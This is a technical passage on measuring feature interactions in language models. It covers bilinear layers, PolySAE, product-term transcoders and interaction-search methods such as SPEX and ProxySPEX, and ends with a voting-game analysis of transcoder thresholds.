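Two of the studies can be roughly compared on the IOI task. With ACDC, about a third of the edges in GPT-2 small are AND edges. In the three larger models of Ma and colleagues, the residual for IOI at the fixed late layers is below 0.05. These results can both be true, even leaving aside the difference in models, because the AND gates in GPT-2 combine heads that work out which name to copy, and the last step adds up the outputs of the name movers. Features at a late layer come after much of this computation, so they mostly contribute to a sum. At the early layers, where more of the computation is still to come, the residuals for the same task are between 0.13 and 0.23.

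## Layers and dictionaries with explicit product terms

All the measurements above start from a trained model and change parts of it to find interactions. One can also build a layer or a dictionary that multiplies its inputs explicitly, so that the strength of each interaction is a number in the weights. Bilinear MLP layers put these products inside the model, while PolySAE puts them in the decoder of a dictionary and leaves the model unchanged.

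### Pair terms in a bilinear layer

In place of one weighted sum and a nonlinear function, a neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

g_a(x) = (w_a · x)(v_a · x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, expand this product over pairs of inputs. For an output direction u, such as the encoder vector of a later feature, let u_a be the weight of neuron a along it. Then

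output along u = Σ_ij Q_ij x_i x_j, where Q_ij = Σ_a u_a w_ai v_aj

Since x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number, one can replace Q_ij and Q_ji by their average, which makes Q symmetric.

If x is a sum of activations a_i times decoder vectors d_i, the interaction term for features i and j is 2 a_i a_j (d_iᵀ Q d_j). With a baseline of zero, this is exactly their second difference. Within one such layer, it doesn't depend on which other features are active, because multiplying two sums never produces a term with three inputs.

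Each feature also has a term with itself, a_i² (d_iᵀ Q d_i), which is the effect it has on its own. Doubling the feature's activation quadruples this effect. Effects that grow linearly require biases, as in (w·x + b)(v·x + c), which expands to a product, two linear terms and a constant. With biases, the layer can approximate every two-input gate, though Pearce and colleagues find that training often fails to use the biases.

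### Ordering the interactions

For a model with 512 dimensions, Q has about 131,000 distinct entries. An eigendecomposition puts them in order. It rewrites Q as a sum over perpendicular unit vectors v_k with weights λ_k, so that

output along u = Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)²

Keeping the terms with the largest λ_k, positive or negative, gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms. The eigenvectors have no cross terms with one another, but the interactions between features are still there, inside the squares. The product x1x2 shows how:

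x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

| Inputs present | ¼(x1 + x2)² | −¼(x1 − x2)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A pure AND therefore appears as two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs. Both are needed to compute the AND. The one with the negative eigenvalue, on its own, computes XOR with its sign reversed.

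### What the weights revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. These eigenvectors were similar across training runs (cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9), and keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In another test, with a rule known in advance, the classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled either one particular "1" or its photographic negative, and a single eigenvector computed that rule.

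For language, they trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on simple stories, then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. They present one circuit, which they say they cherry-picked. Its output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The largest pair terms join a negation feature to a feature that promotes words such as "bad", while both kinds of input feature have negligible terms with themselves. So where the model would otherwise predict "bad", a "not" makes it predict "good".

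Q for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, the pattern of an AND. Their two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active. This is much better evidence for a conjunction than two edges in an attribution graph, because the missing self-terms show that neither input contributes by itself. But the output feature still has to pass the autoencoder's selection rule, so the sum of its pair terms can hide further gates, as a sum of edges does.

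Many other features had simple interactions. Across this model and two larger ones (162 and 335 million parameters), two eigenvectors were enough for most output features to reach a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where they were active. But the result depends heavily on the dictionary. In the largest model, training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

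The pair terms are also exact for only one layer at a time. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so the output of twelve layers can contain products of up to 4,096 factors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), which studies transformers with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention, notes that the full table of weights for a deep network can be too large to write down, so it works with the individual layers' tables instead.

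### The cost of changing the model

Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse than standard gated layers, which partly answers the objection that studying them explains only models nobody uses. In Pearce and colleagues' tests on models of about 30 million parameters, a standard gated layer reached the bilinear layer's final loss with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the loss was 1.336 for the gated layer and 1.337 for the bilinear layer.

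Riggs, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between the two kinds of MLP. Also replacing softmax attention with a bilinear version required about 4% more data. Both bilinear variants did much worse in earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for the standard design. All these models are small by current standards, so the experiments could have missed a penalty that grows with scale.

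Training from scratch may not be necessary. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the gated layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. After 400 million tokens, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But an AND found in the converted model may be absent from the original, as with the GPT-2 retrained for sparse attention.

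### Gated layers are nearly products

Most current language models already multiply inside their MLPs. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, as the most widely adopted gated layer. Each of its neurons computes

u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

Here u and g are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A bilinear neuron is the same without the sigmoid.

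Suppose one input contributes 2 to u and nothing to g, and another contributes only to g. With either input absent, both kinds of neuron output 0, so the output with both present is their second difference:

| Contribution to g | SwiGLU neuron | Bilinear neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| −4 | −0.1 | −8 |

When g is large and positive, the SwiGLU neuron nearly matches the bilinear neuron, and when g is strongly negative, the SwiGLU neuron is almost off. A third input can therefore switch off an interaction between two others. If the second input contributes 4 to g and a third contributes −8, the interaction of the first two falls from 7.9 to −0.1 in the SwiGLU neuron but stays at 8 in the bilinear neuron. We can tell from the weights of a SwiGLU layer which inputs a neuron could multiply, but whether it multiplies them on a given prompt depends on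 the value of g.

Strongly active gated neurons are approximately bilinear, and Shabalin and Piotrowski use this to give each neuron two encoder directions. By the identity above, ug = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)², so large positive outputs correspond to the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors and large negative outputs to their difference. They matched these directions against transcoder encoders when identifying neuron features.

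A transcoder feature with the first of these encoders adds u and g where the neuron multiplies them. Its pre-activation is 6 when u and g are both 3, and also when u is 6 and g is 0, but the neuron's output is close to 9 in the first case and exactly 0 in the second. So even a feature that matches a neuron well can replace a product with a thresholded sum.

### Towards a bilinear transcoder

A transcoder with explicit products might avoid that mismatch. The nearest published design is a preliminary one from Anthropic. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with

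f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × (U_t V_t x)

Each term multiplies a gate, which is zero on most tokens, by a linear transformation of the whole input. The vector a term writes therefore depends on what else is in the input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same vector. The researchers wanted an alternative to lookup table features such as "_6 + _9".

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, for the same number of active units. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched those of the original MLP much better than the transcoders' did. This is partly a matter of capacity, since a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, while a single transform can have a rank of 512.

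The products were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues tried listing the pairs of features that interact most strongly through each transform, but could make little sense of the lists. Labelling the edges of an attribution graph with the transforms that carried them worked better, though some labels were uninformative. For example, a "France" transform carried an edge from "France" to "Paris".

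In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) put products in the encoder of a dictionary. Each feature is a weighted sum of squares, such as (w1·x)² + (w2·x)². They describe this sum as a conjunction detector for w1 and w2. But if the two directions are perpendicular, the sum is 0 when neither is present, 1 when either is present alone and 2 when both are, so there is no interaction unless a threshold follows.

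In the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, features made of several squares reconstructed activations better than features made of one. Autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty shared 15–50% of their individual features, though those with similar penalties shared more than 90% of the space their features span. A product in one dictionary might therefore be missing from another.

### PolySAE

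*PolySAE*, by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, keeps the ordinary linear encoder and puts the products in the decoder. If z is the vector of feature activations, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z⊗z) + λ₃Γ(z⊗z⊗z)

where z⊗z lists the products of all pairs of activations and z⊗z⊗z those of all triples. With λ₂ and λ₃ at zero, this is a standard sparse autoencoder.

The motivating example is "Starbucks". A linear decoder with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can only add their vectors, so it needs a separate feature to represent the company accurately. A product term can add a third vector whenever both features are active. In the trained dictionary for GPT-2 small, the pair "star" and "coffee" picked out text about Starbucks; the standard autoencoder instead had a feature for Apple and Google.

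Storing a vector for every pair would be far too expensive. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, which for GPT-2 small would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead compresses z to 64 weighted sums, squares each one, and lets each square add one fixed vector to the output. Squaring a sum creates the products. If "star" and "coffee" have activations s and c and weights of 0.6 and 0.5 in one of the sums, then

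(0.6s + 0.5c)² = 0.36s² + 0.60sc + 0.25c²

and 0.60sc is the interaction. Cubing the sums produces the triples in the same way, and adds to the pairs as well through terms such as s²c. The whole scheme adds about 3% to the number of parameters. The price is that all 134 million pairs share 64 output vectors, so their interactions can't be set independently.

The researchers tested the dictionaries by using the single best feature to classify texts, for instance by news topic or programming language. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. These are averages over three ways of enforcing sparsity:

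| Model | F1, standard | F1, PolySAE | Error, standard | Error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

The classification gains are substantial, though smallest for Gemma. The classifier uses only the encoder's activations, so the gains show that training with product terms leads to better linear features, not that the products themselves are meaningful. Reconstruction error is a more direct test, and it didn't improve. Training could use the extra terms wherever they helped, so if products were an important part of how these activations are built, the error would probably have fallen.

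### Co-occurrence and computation

The product terms do not simply record which features tend to appear together. The strength of each pair's quadratic term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active on the same token, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard autoencoder's features. However, random weights would probably also show a low correlation. A more encouraging result is that GPT-4o-mini, when rating 70,000 of the stronger interactions, gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two features.

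A product term in PolySAE can be meaningful without matching a computation that the model performs, because the encoder runs after the model has produced the activation. For example, the model might look up "Starbucks" as a memorised name and write a vector that happens to resemble both "star" and "coffee". PolySAE would then represent that vector with two features and their product, even though the model never combined them. Removing the two features at an earlier layer, separately and together, would show whether the "Starbucks" part of the later activation depends on both.

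The published steering experiment doesn't answer this. It added the first-order decoder vectors of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the combined concept became more likely as the next word. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's vectors did better than the standard autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the experiment left out the product term, so any multiplication that produced "Keystone" took place in GPT-2's later layers.

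## Searching for interactions among thousands of features

In a dictionary with product terms, the weights show which features interact. Finding interactions in an ordinary model requires removing features together and rerunning the model, and a 30-token prompt can easily have 3,000 active features. A pairwise model predicts the output from a constant, one coefficient per feature and one per pair of features, so for n features it has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients.

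| Active features | Pairs | Pairwise coefficients | Groups of three | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 137 | 560 | 65,536 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,501 | 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 3,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 billion | about 10⁹⁰³ |

If all other features stay present, testing a pair takes only one new run, with both features removed, because the normal run and the runs with a single feature removed can be reused across pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 120 multiple-choice questions in 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor, or about 14 milliseconds per question. At that speed, testing every pair of 3,000 features on one prompt takes 18 hours, and testing every group of three takes two years. Testing every pair is therefore possible on one prompt but impractical on hundreds. It also misses gates that turn off only when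 three or more inputs are removed.

Fitting a full pairwise model takes no less computation. In their 16-feature experiments, Ma and colleagues fitted 137 coefficients to 256 runs. At the same ratio of runs to coefficients, 1,000 features would require about 935,000 runs. Methods that need less computation have to assume something about the function.

### Exact scores for about 20 inputs

Exact algorithms require no assumptions, but they need the output for every coalition of inputs. Kim and Lee's TT-FSI computes Faith-Shap scores in two stages. The first is the Möbius transform, which takes one input at a time and subtracts the outputs without it from the outputs with it. The second adds a correction from groups larger than the chosen order. The weights in this correction depend only on group sizes, so the algorithm can process the inputs one by one and keep only two running counts. It tracks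 these counts with a tensor train, which is a chain of small tables.

With 14 inputs and groups of up to three, the algorithm takes 25 milliseconds and 21 MB of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 4.1 GB for the exact mode of SHAP-IQ, a standard software library. With 20 inputs it takes 8 seconds, while SHAP-IQ runs out of memory at 16. But the algorithm needs all 1,048,576 outputs before it can start, and an 8-billion-parameter model would take about four hours to produce them. Kim and Lee put the limit at around 25 inputs. They tested it on tables of data, such as house prices and credit records.

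Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, avoid listing every coalition by fitting a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the model near one input. The surrogate is a weighted sum of products in which each input variable appears at most once, and a network of small tables stores the weights compactly. To score a pair of variables, the method sets all the others to the same strength t. The pair's second difference is then a polynomial in t, which n − 1 values of t determine, where n is the number of input variables. Each value takes four evaluations, so scoring a pair requires 4(n − 1) evaluations of the surrogate and none of the model.

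The scores are exact for the surrogate, which may not match the model. On a small medical dataset, their average cosine similarity with the model's exact scores was 0.994 for single inputs, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for groups of three. A sampling method with 1,000 model calls did about as well on pairs (0.63) and groups of three (0.18), but took over a hundred times as long per explanation, not counting the time to prepare the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues also tried functions of up to 100 inputs, but checked only whether the method found the right single inputs. They warn that the method can perform poorly where a function saturates or changes abruptly, and a transcoder's thresholds are abrupt changes.

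### Hessian-vector products

With second derivatives, one calculation covers a whole row of pairs. If g(x) is the gradient of the output, then for any direction r

Hr = the rate of change of g(x + εr) as ε moves away from 0

In a Hessian-vector product, setting the vector r to 1 for feature i and 0 for all others gives the second derivatives of every pair that includes feature i. For 3,000 features, 3,000 of these products give the whole Hessian, which has only 9 million entries.

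Words are harder to handle than features because each word's embedding is a long vector. A text of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has a Hessian H with about 17 trillion entries. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) avoid building it in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. For each token, they draw random vectors r with entries of 1 or −1 in that token's embedding and 0 elsewhere, compute Hr, keep only the part that belongs to the same token, and average its size. This measures the curvature within one token's embedding but discards the interactions with other tokens, which Hr also contains. The method then combines the result with two other measures into one score per token, so it is still first-order attribution.

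Random vectors could also help to find pairs, although this is a suggestion from the algebra and not a tested method. If every feature gets a random entry of 1 or −1, then the square of entry i of Hr averages to

Σ_j H_ij²

because the cross terms cancel. A few dozen products would thus rank the features by their total second derivatives, and only the highest would need a full row.

All of this assumes that a derivative at one point predicts the effect of removing features. That assumption fails for thresholded features. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), which applies Hessians to tokens, notes that saturation can also hide interactions. Integrated Hessians reduce that problem by using many points along a path, but with 50 to 300 points, 3,000 features would need 150,000 to 900,000 Hessian-vector products. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating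 only the leading eigenvectors of their smoothed Hessian when there are too many inputs to compute it in full.

### SPEX: few interactions, each with few inputs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few groups of inputs matter and that these groups are small. In terms of the Boolean Fourier expansion, this means that few coefficients are large and that they belong to small groups. Each model run then gives information about many groups at once, and the method works out which ones matter in much the same way as a receiver decodes a message from a noisy channel:

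1. Choose eight random sets of inputs and run the model on all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of switching them. An input that belongs to two of the chosen sets switches twice and so returns to its original state.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This sorts all 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one.
3. Repeat the 256 runs with a further fixed set of inputs switched. A group's coefficient changes sign if that set contains an odd number of the group's members. The pattern of signs over many such sets identifies the group.
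4. Subtract each coefficient found from every bin that contains it. Bins that had two large coefficients may now have one, so the search can continue.

Suppose a bin's only large coefficient belongs to the pair of inputs B and D. Switching B alone reverses the sign, but switching both B and D leaves it unchanged. Switching each input separately would identify any group, but with 1,000 inputs it would take 1,000 repetitions of step 3. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code to choose which sets of inputs to switch, and needs only 55 repetitions. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when smaller coefficients in a bin obscure the sign of the large one. It can recover a group if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can find a pair even with three signs wrong.

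The procedure runs three times with different random sets, which takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls for any number of inputs from 974 to 1,992. By the same formula, 3,000 inputs would take 46,848 calls, about 1% of the number needed to test every pair. The procedure also covers groups of up to five.

Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered terms predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text, using R²:

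| Task | Inputs | Best additive fit | Fit with all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |
| Questions about several articles | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |

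SPEX fits better than the additive models everywhere, and about as well as a fit with all pairs where that was feasible. But on long texts it leaves a quarter to nearly half of the variation unexplained. For reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, it found an average of only 86 terms, so it probably missed many small effects of individual words. This could be a serious problem with dictionary features. If each of 3,000 features has a modest effect of its own, the function has at least 3,000 non-negligible coefficients even without interactions, and they would have to share 768 bins. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the function isn't sparse.

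The most convincing example is a simple test of an interaction that SPEX found in GPT-4o mini's answers to a trivial variant of the trolley problem. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time, apparently because the variant resembled the original dilemma. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

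### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX makes a further assumption, which is that an important group usually contains important smaller groups. Decision trees suit functions of this kind, because they build up a combination one input at a time. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, typically 2 to 8 times n log₂ n of them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
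3. Read the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keep the largest, of which about 200 were usually enough.
4. Optionally, refit the chosen coefficients to the original runs.

The third step is exact and needs no model calls. At each split, let L be the coefficient for a group of inputs in the branch where the split input is absent, and R the coefficient for the same group in the branch where it is present. The step replaces L and R with (L + R)/2 for that group and (L − R)/2 for the group with the split input added.

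For example, a tree for the AND of x1 and x2 splits first on x1 and then, if x1 is present, on x2. The inner split has leaves of 0 and 1, so its constant is ½ and its coefficient for x2 is −½. The outer split combines these with the 0 in its other branch to give the Fourier expansion of the AND, which has a constant of ¼, a coefficient of −¼ for each input and a coefficient of ¼ for the pair.

To check the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and image captions and listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group, they calculated what share of its subsets with one fewer member were also on the list. The average was above 80%. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2-of-3 gate scores exactly 80% even though it has no pair terms below its only interaction. Its single inputs raise the score, since they always pass when the constant is on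 the list. It is more persuasive that, by a stricter measure, nearly all groups could be built by adding members one at a time in some order, with every intermediate group also on the list.

An AND satisfies the assumption perfectly because all of its Fourier coefficients have the same size. XOR violates it because neither input has any effect on average, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. The researchers confirmed this weakness by testing boosted trees on artificial functions made of ten parities of five inputs each, and the trees did badly.

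On real tasks with 60 to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, and its R² was roughly 15–25% higher than that of a sparse additive fit. Fitting the trees takes time, so ProxySPEX was only three to five times faster overall. The reduction in calls may also shrink as inputs are added, because the number of calls ProxySPEX uses grows with n log₂ n, which is faster than the number SPEX needs. For 3,000 inputs, the usual range is about 69,000 to 277,000 calls. Fewer may be enough, since Butler and colleagues studied interactions among 50,000 training images with 300,000 retrained models, well below the usual range for that many inputs.

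### Correcting the trees

Interactions that come from trees describe the trees, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, adds a correction. Interaction indices are linear, so

score in the model = score in the trees + score in the difference between them

The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the same runs used to train the trees. It computes the first term faster than ProxySPEX because it works directly from the trees' leaves. Each leaf is an AND of some inputs being present and others being absent, and its contribution to any index has a simple formula.

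A pair can have a nonzero score in a tree only if both inputs lie on one path from the root to a leaf. A tree with five levels of splits has at most 98 such pairs, so 500 trees have at most 49,000, out of the 4.5 million possible pairs of 3,000 inputs. This makes the search fast, but any pair that never shares a path gets a score of exactly zero.

The correction could in principle restore those pairs, but it is noisy. For groups of size k ≥ 2, its variance grows like n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For groups of three among 3,000 features, the second condition requires far more than 9 million runs.

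Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with over 1,000 inputs. But measuring the error requires knowing the true scores. For the larger data tables, the researchers could compute those scores because the model being explained was itself a set of trees, which favours a tree-based method. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they used 60 to 72 words and image patches as inputs. In this test, the trees alone gave better explanations than the earlier methods, and adding the correction took about ten times as long without improving them.

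### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

These methods have come closest to a model's internals in a ProxySPEX study of attention heads. Butler and colleagues took three groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they set random subsets of the heads to zero 5,000 times and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, which took about two and a half hours. A full pairwise model of 96 heads has 4,657 coefficients, so 5,000 runs would barely have been enough to determine them without an assumption about which ones matter.

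They then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. At every level of pruning, these models were more accurate than those chosen by an additive fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. The fitted interactions therefore helped predict the effect of new combinations of heads.

In early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In the last layers, interactions within a layer accounted for most of the effect. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that dictionary features usually interact less at later layers, but the experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Using accuracy as the measure can itself create interactions. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones. If a layer has two heads that each write 1, removing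 one leaves a total of 1, which the scaling doubles back to 2. The heads then look redundant even though their outputs simply add. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain the trend by itself, but it may have created some of the interactions within layers.

### From words and heads to dictionary features

Of the methods in this section, only the pairwise fits of Ma and colleagues have been run on dictionary features, and they covered at most 20 features at a time. (*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* also tested a small selection of pairs of transcoder features.) The others have been run on these inputs:

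| Method | Inputs in published tests | Most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TT-FSI | Columns of data tables | 20 |
| Tensor-network surrogate | Columns of data tables, artificial functions | 100 |
| HETA | Tokens | One score per token, no pairs |
| SPEX | Words, sentences, image patches | About 2,000 |
| ProxySPEX | Words, sentences, image patches, training images, attention heads | 512 words, 96 heads, 50,000 training images |
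| ProxySHAP | Columns of data tables, words, image patches, graph nodes | Over 1,000 |

At 14 milliseconds per run, the 46,848 runs SPEX needs for 3,000 inputs would take about 11 minutes on one prompt, so computing time doesn't explain the gap.

The masks are a more likely obstacle, because SPEX and ProxySPEX remove about half of the inputs in each run. A review with half its words missing still has a recognisable sentiment, but a model with half of its active features set to zero may produce little of interest. Interactions in the masked runs may also differ from those in the normal run, as they do in the 2-of-3 gate.

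Removing fewer features per run keeps the model closer to normal but gives less information about pairs. In 50,000 runs that each remove half the features at random, any given pair is missing together about 12,500 times. If each run removes 5%, this happens about 125 times, and at 1% only about 5 times. SPEX depends on its particular masks, but one can fit trees to any masks, so a tree method using masks that remove few features may be the most practical of these approaches for dictionary features. This method would have to rely even more on its assumption about smaller groups, since few runs would remove any given group of three or more features.

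### Screening by first-order score

The simplest way to reduce the number of pairs is to give each feature a first-order score and test only pairs of the highest-scoring features. Keeping 16 of 3,000 features reduces 4.5 million pairs to 120. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they chose the 16 most active features. This works if features that matter in combination also matter individually, but one can easily construct a gate whose inputs matter only in combination.

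Suppose the output is 1 if the model has evidence of two concepts, and that each concept has two interchangeable features:

(A or B) and (C or D)

If a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four features, one way to build the gate is ReLU(min(1, a + b) + min(1, c + d) − 1). The output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 when none are.

| Score of each feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Noising | 0 |
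| Denoising | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ¼ |
| Shapley value | ¼ |

Removing any one feature doesn't change the output because its partner remains, and restoring any one doesn't change it because the other concept is still missing. A screen based on ablation, patching or gradients would therefore discard all four features, although together they fully determine the output. Sparse dictionaries often spread a single concept over several features, so this gate is plausible.

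Even testing every pair of features misses the conjunction in this gate. With the other features present, A and B have a second difference of −1, as do C and D, so the test correctly identifies two redundant pairs. But A and C have a second difference of 0, because B and D are still present. The conjunction of the two concepts appears only when one removes A and B together, C and D together, and then all four. Merging redundant features into supernodes before searching for ANDs would solve this.

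Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do detect these features, but other gates defeat them as well. Take an output that is 1 when exactly two of four inputs are present and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

where s is the sum of the inputs. With all four present, every score in the table is 0. The average effect of an input over all coalitions is 0 too, so boosted trees would have trouble finding a first split. Yet removing any two inputs changes the output from 0 to 1.

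### A transcoder feature as a weighted voting game

All of these methods treat the model as a black box. In a replacement model, however, every feature applies a known threshold to a known sum, so each feature is a weighted voting game, in which a coalition wins if its members' total weight exceeds a quota. The weights are the contributions on the edges, and the quota is q = θ − b, the threshold minus the bias. John Banzhaf developed the single-player version of his score for voting systems of this kind in the 1960s. The analysis that follows is derived from the definitions of transcoders and interaction indices and is not a published result.

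Take two inputs with positive contributions c_i ≥ c_j, and let w be the total contribution of the other inputs that are present. If the output is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, the pair's second difference depends only on w:

| Total of the others, w | What activates the feature | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Above q | The others alone | 0 |
| From q − c_j to q | Either input | −1 |
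| From q − c_i to q − c_j | The larger input | 0 |
| From q − c_i − c_j to q − c_i | Only both together | +1 |
| Below q − c_i − c_j | Nothing | 0 |

(A total exactly at a boundary belongs to the lower row, because the feature must exceed its threshold to activate.) A pair is therefore conjunctive in one band of totals and redundant in another, and each band is as wide as the smaller contribution.

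For the prompt itself, where all the other inputs are present, the table reduces to a rule about the margin m:

- If both contributions are at least m, the pair is conjunctive.
- If both are below m but their sum is at least m, the pair is redundant.
- Otherwise the pair has no interaction in whether the feature is active.

Sorting a feature's incoming edges by size is enough to find every conjunctive and redundant pair, with no further runs of the model.

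The Banzhaf score averages over all coalitions of the other inputs, so it equals the share of coalitions in the conjunctive band minus the share in the redundant band. In the earlier gate, A, B, C, D and E contribute 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, and the threshold is 0.9. For the pair B and C, the conjunctive band runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and the redundant band from 0.6 to 0.9. Of the eight coalitions of A, D and E, only D alone (0.2) falls in the conjunctive band, while A alone (0.8) and all three together (0.7) fall in the redundant band. The score is therefore (1 − 2)/8 = −⅛. B and C are redundant on the actual prompt, where A, D and E are all present.

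Even with thousands of inputs, one can count how many coalitions have each total without listing them. The count starts with the empty coalition, whose total is 0. For each input in turn, one copies the counts, shifts the copy by that input's contribution, and adds it to the original. With totals rounded to 2,000 levels, 3,000 inputs take about 6 million additions. Undoing the steps for two inputs gives the counts without that pair, so scoring all 4.5 million pairs takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ additions, or minutes on an ordinary processor. Rounding can misplace coalitions whose totals are very close to a boundary.

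The same procedure can give more weight to coalitions that resemble the prompt. If each of the other inputs is present with probability 0.95 instead of 0.5, the score describes what happens when a few of them are missing. This avoids the problem with half-empty masks. Scoring the activation instead of whether the feature is on requires adding up the second differences of the activation over all the rows, because even a pair in the third row then interacts.

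The analysis has several limits. It covers one feature at a time, but the route from a feature to the model's answer usually passes through many others. It assumes that inputs can be removed independently, although an earlier input may help activate a later one. Under a TopK rule, the quota depends on the other features, so a feature isn't a simple voting game. Finally, the gates belong to the transcoder, and the original MLP may not have them.

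The voting analysis is therefore best suited to proposing candidate pairs. The second-difference test can then check each pair on the original MLP with four evaluations of one layer. For a model with 32 layers, checking 10,000 pairs would take 40,000 such evaluations, which is no more compute than about 1,250 full runs.
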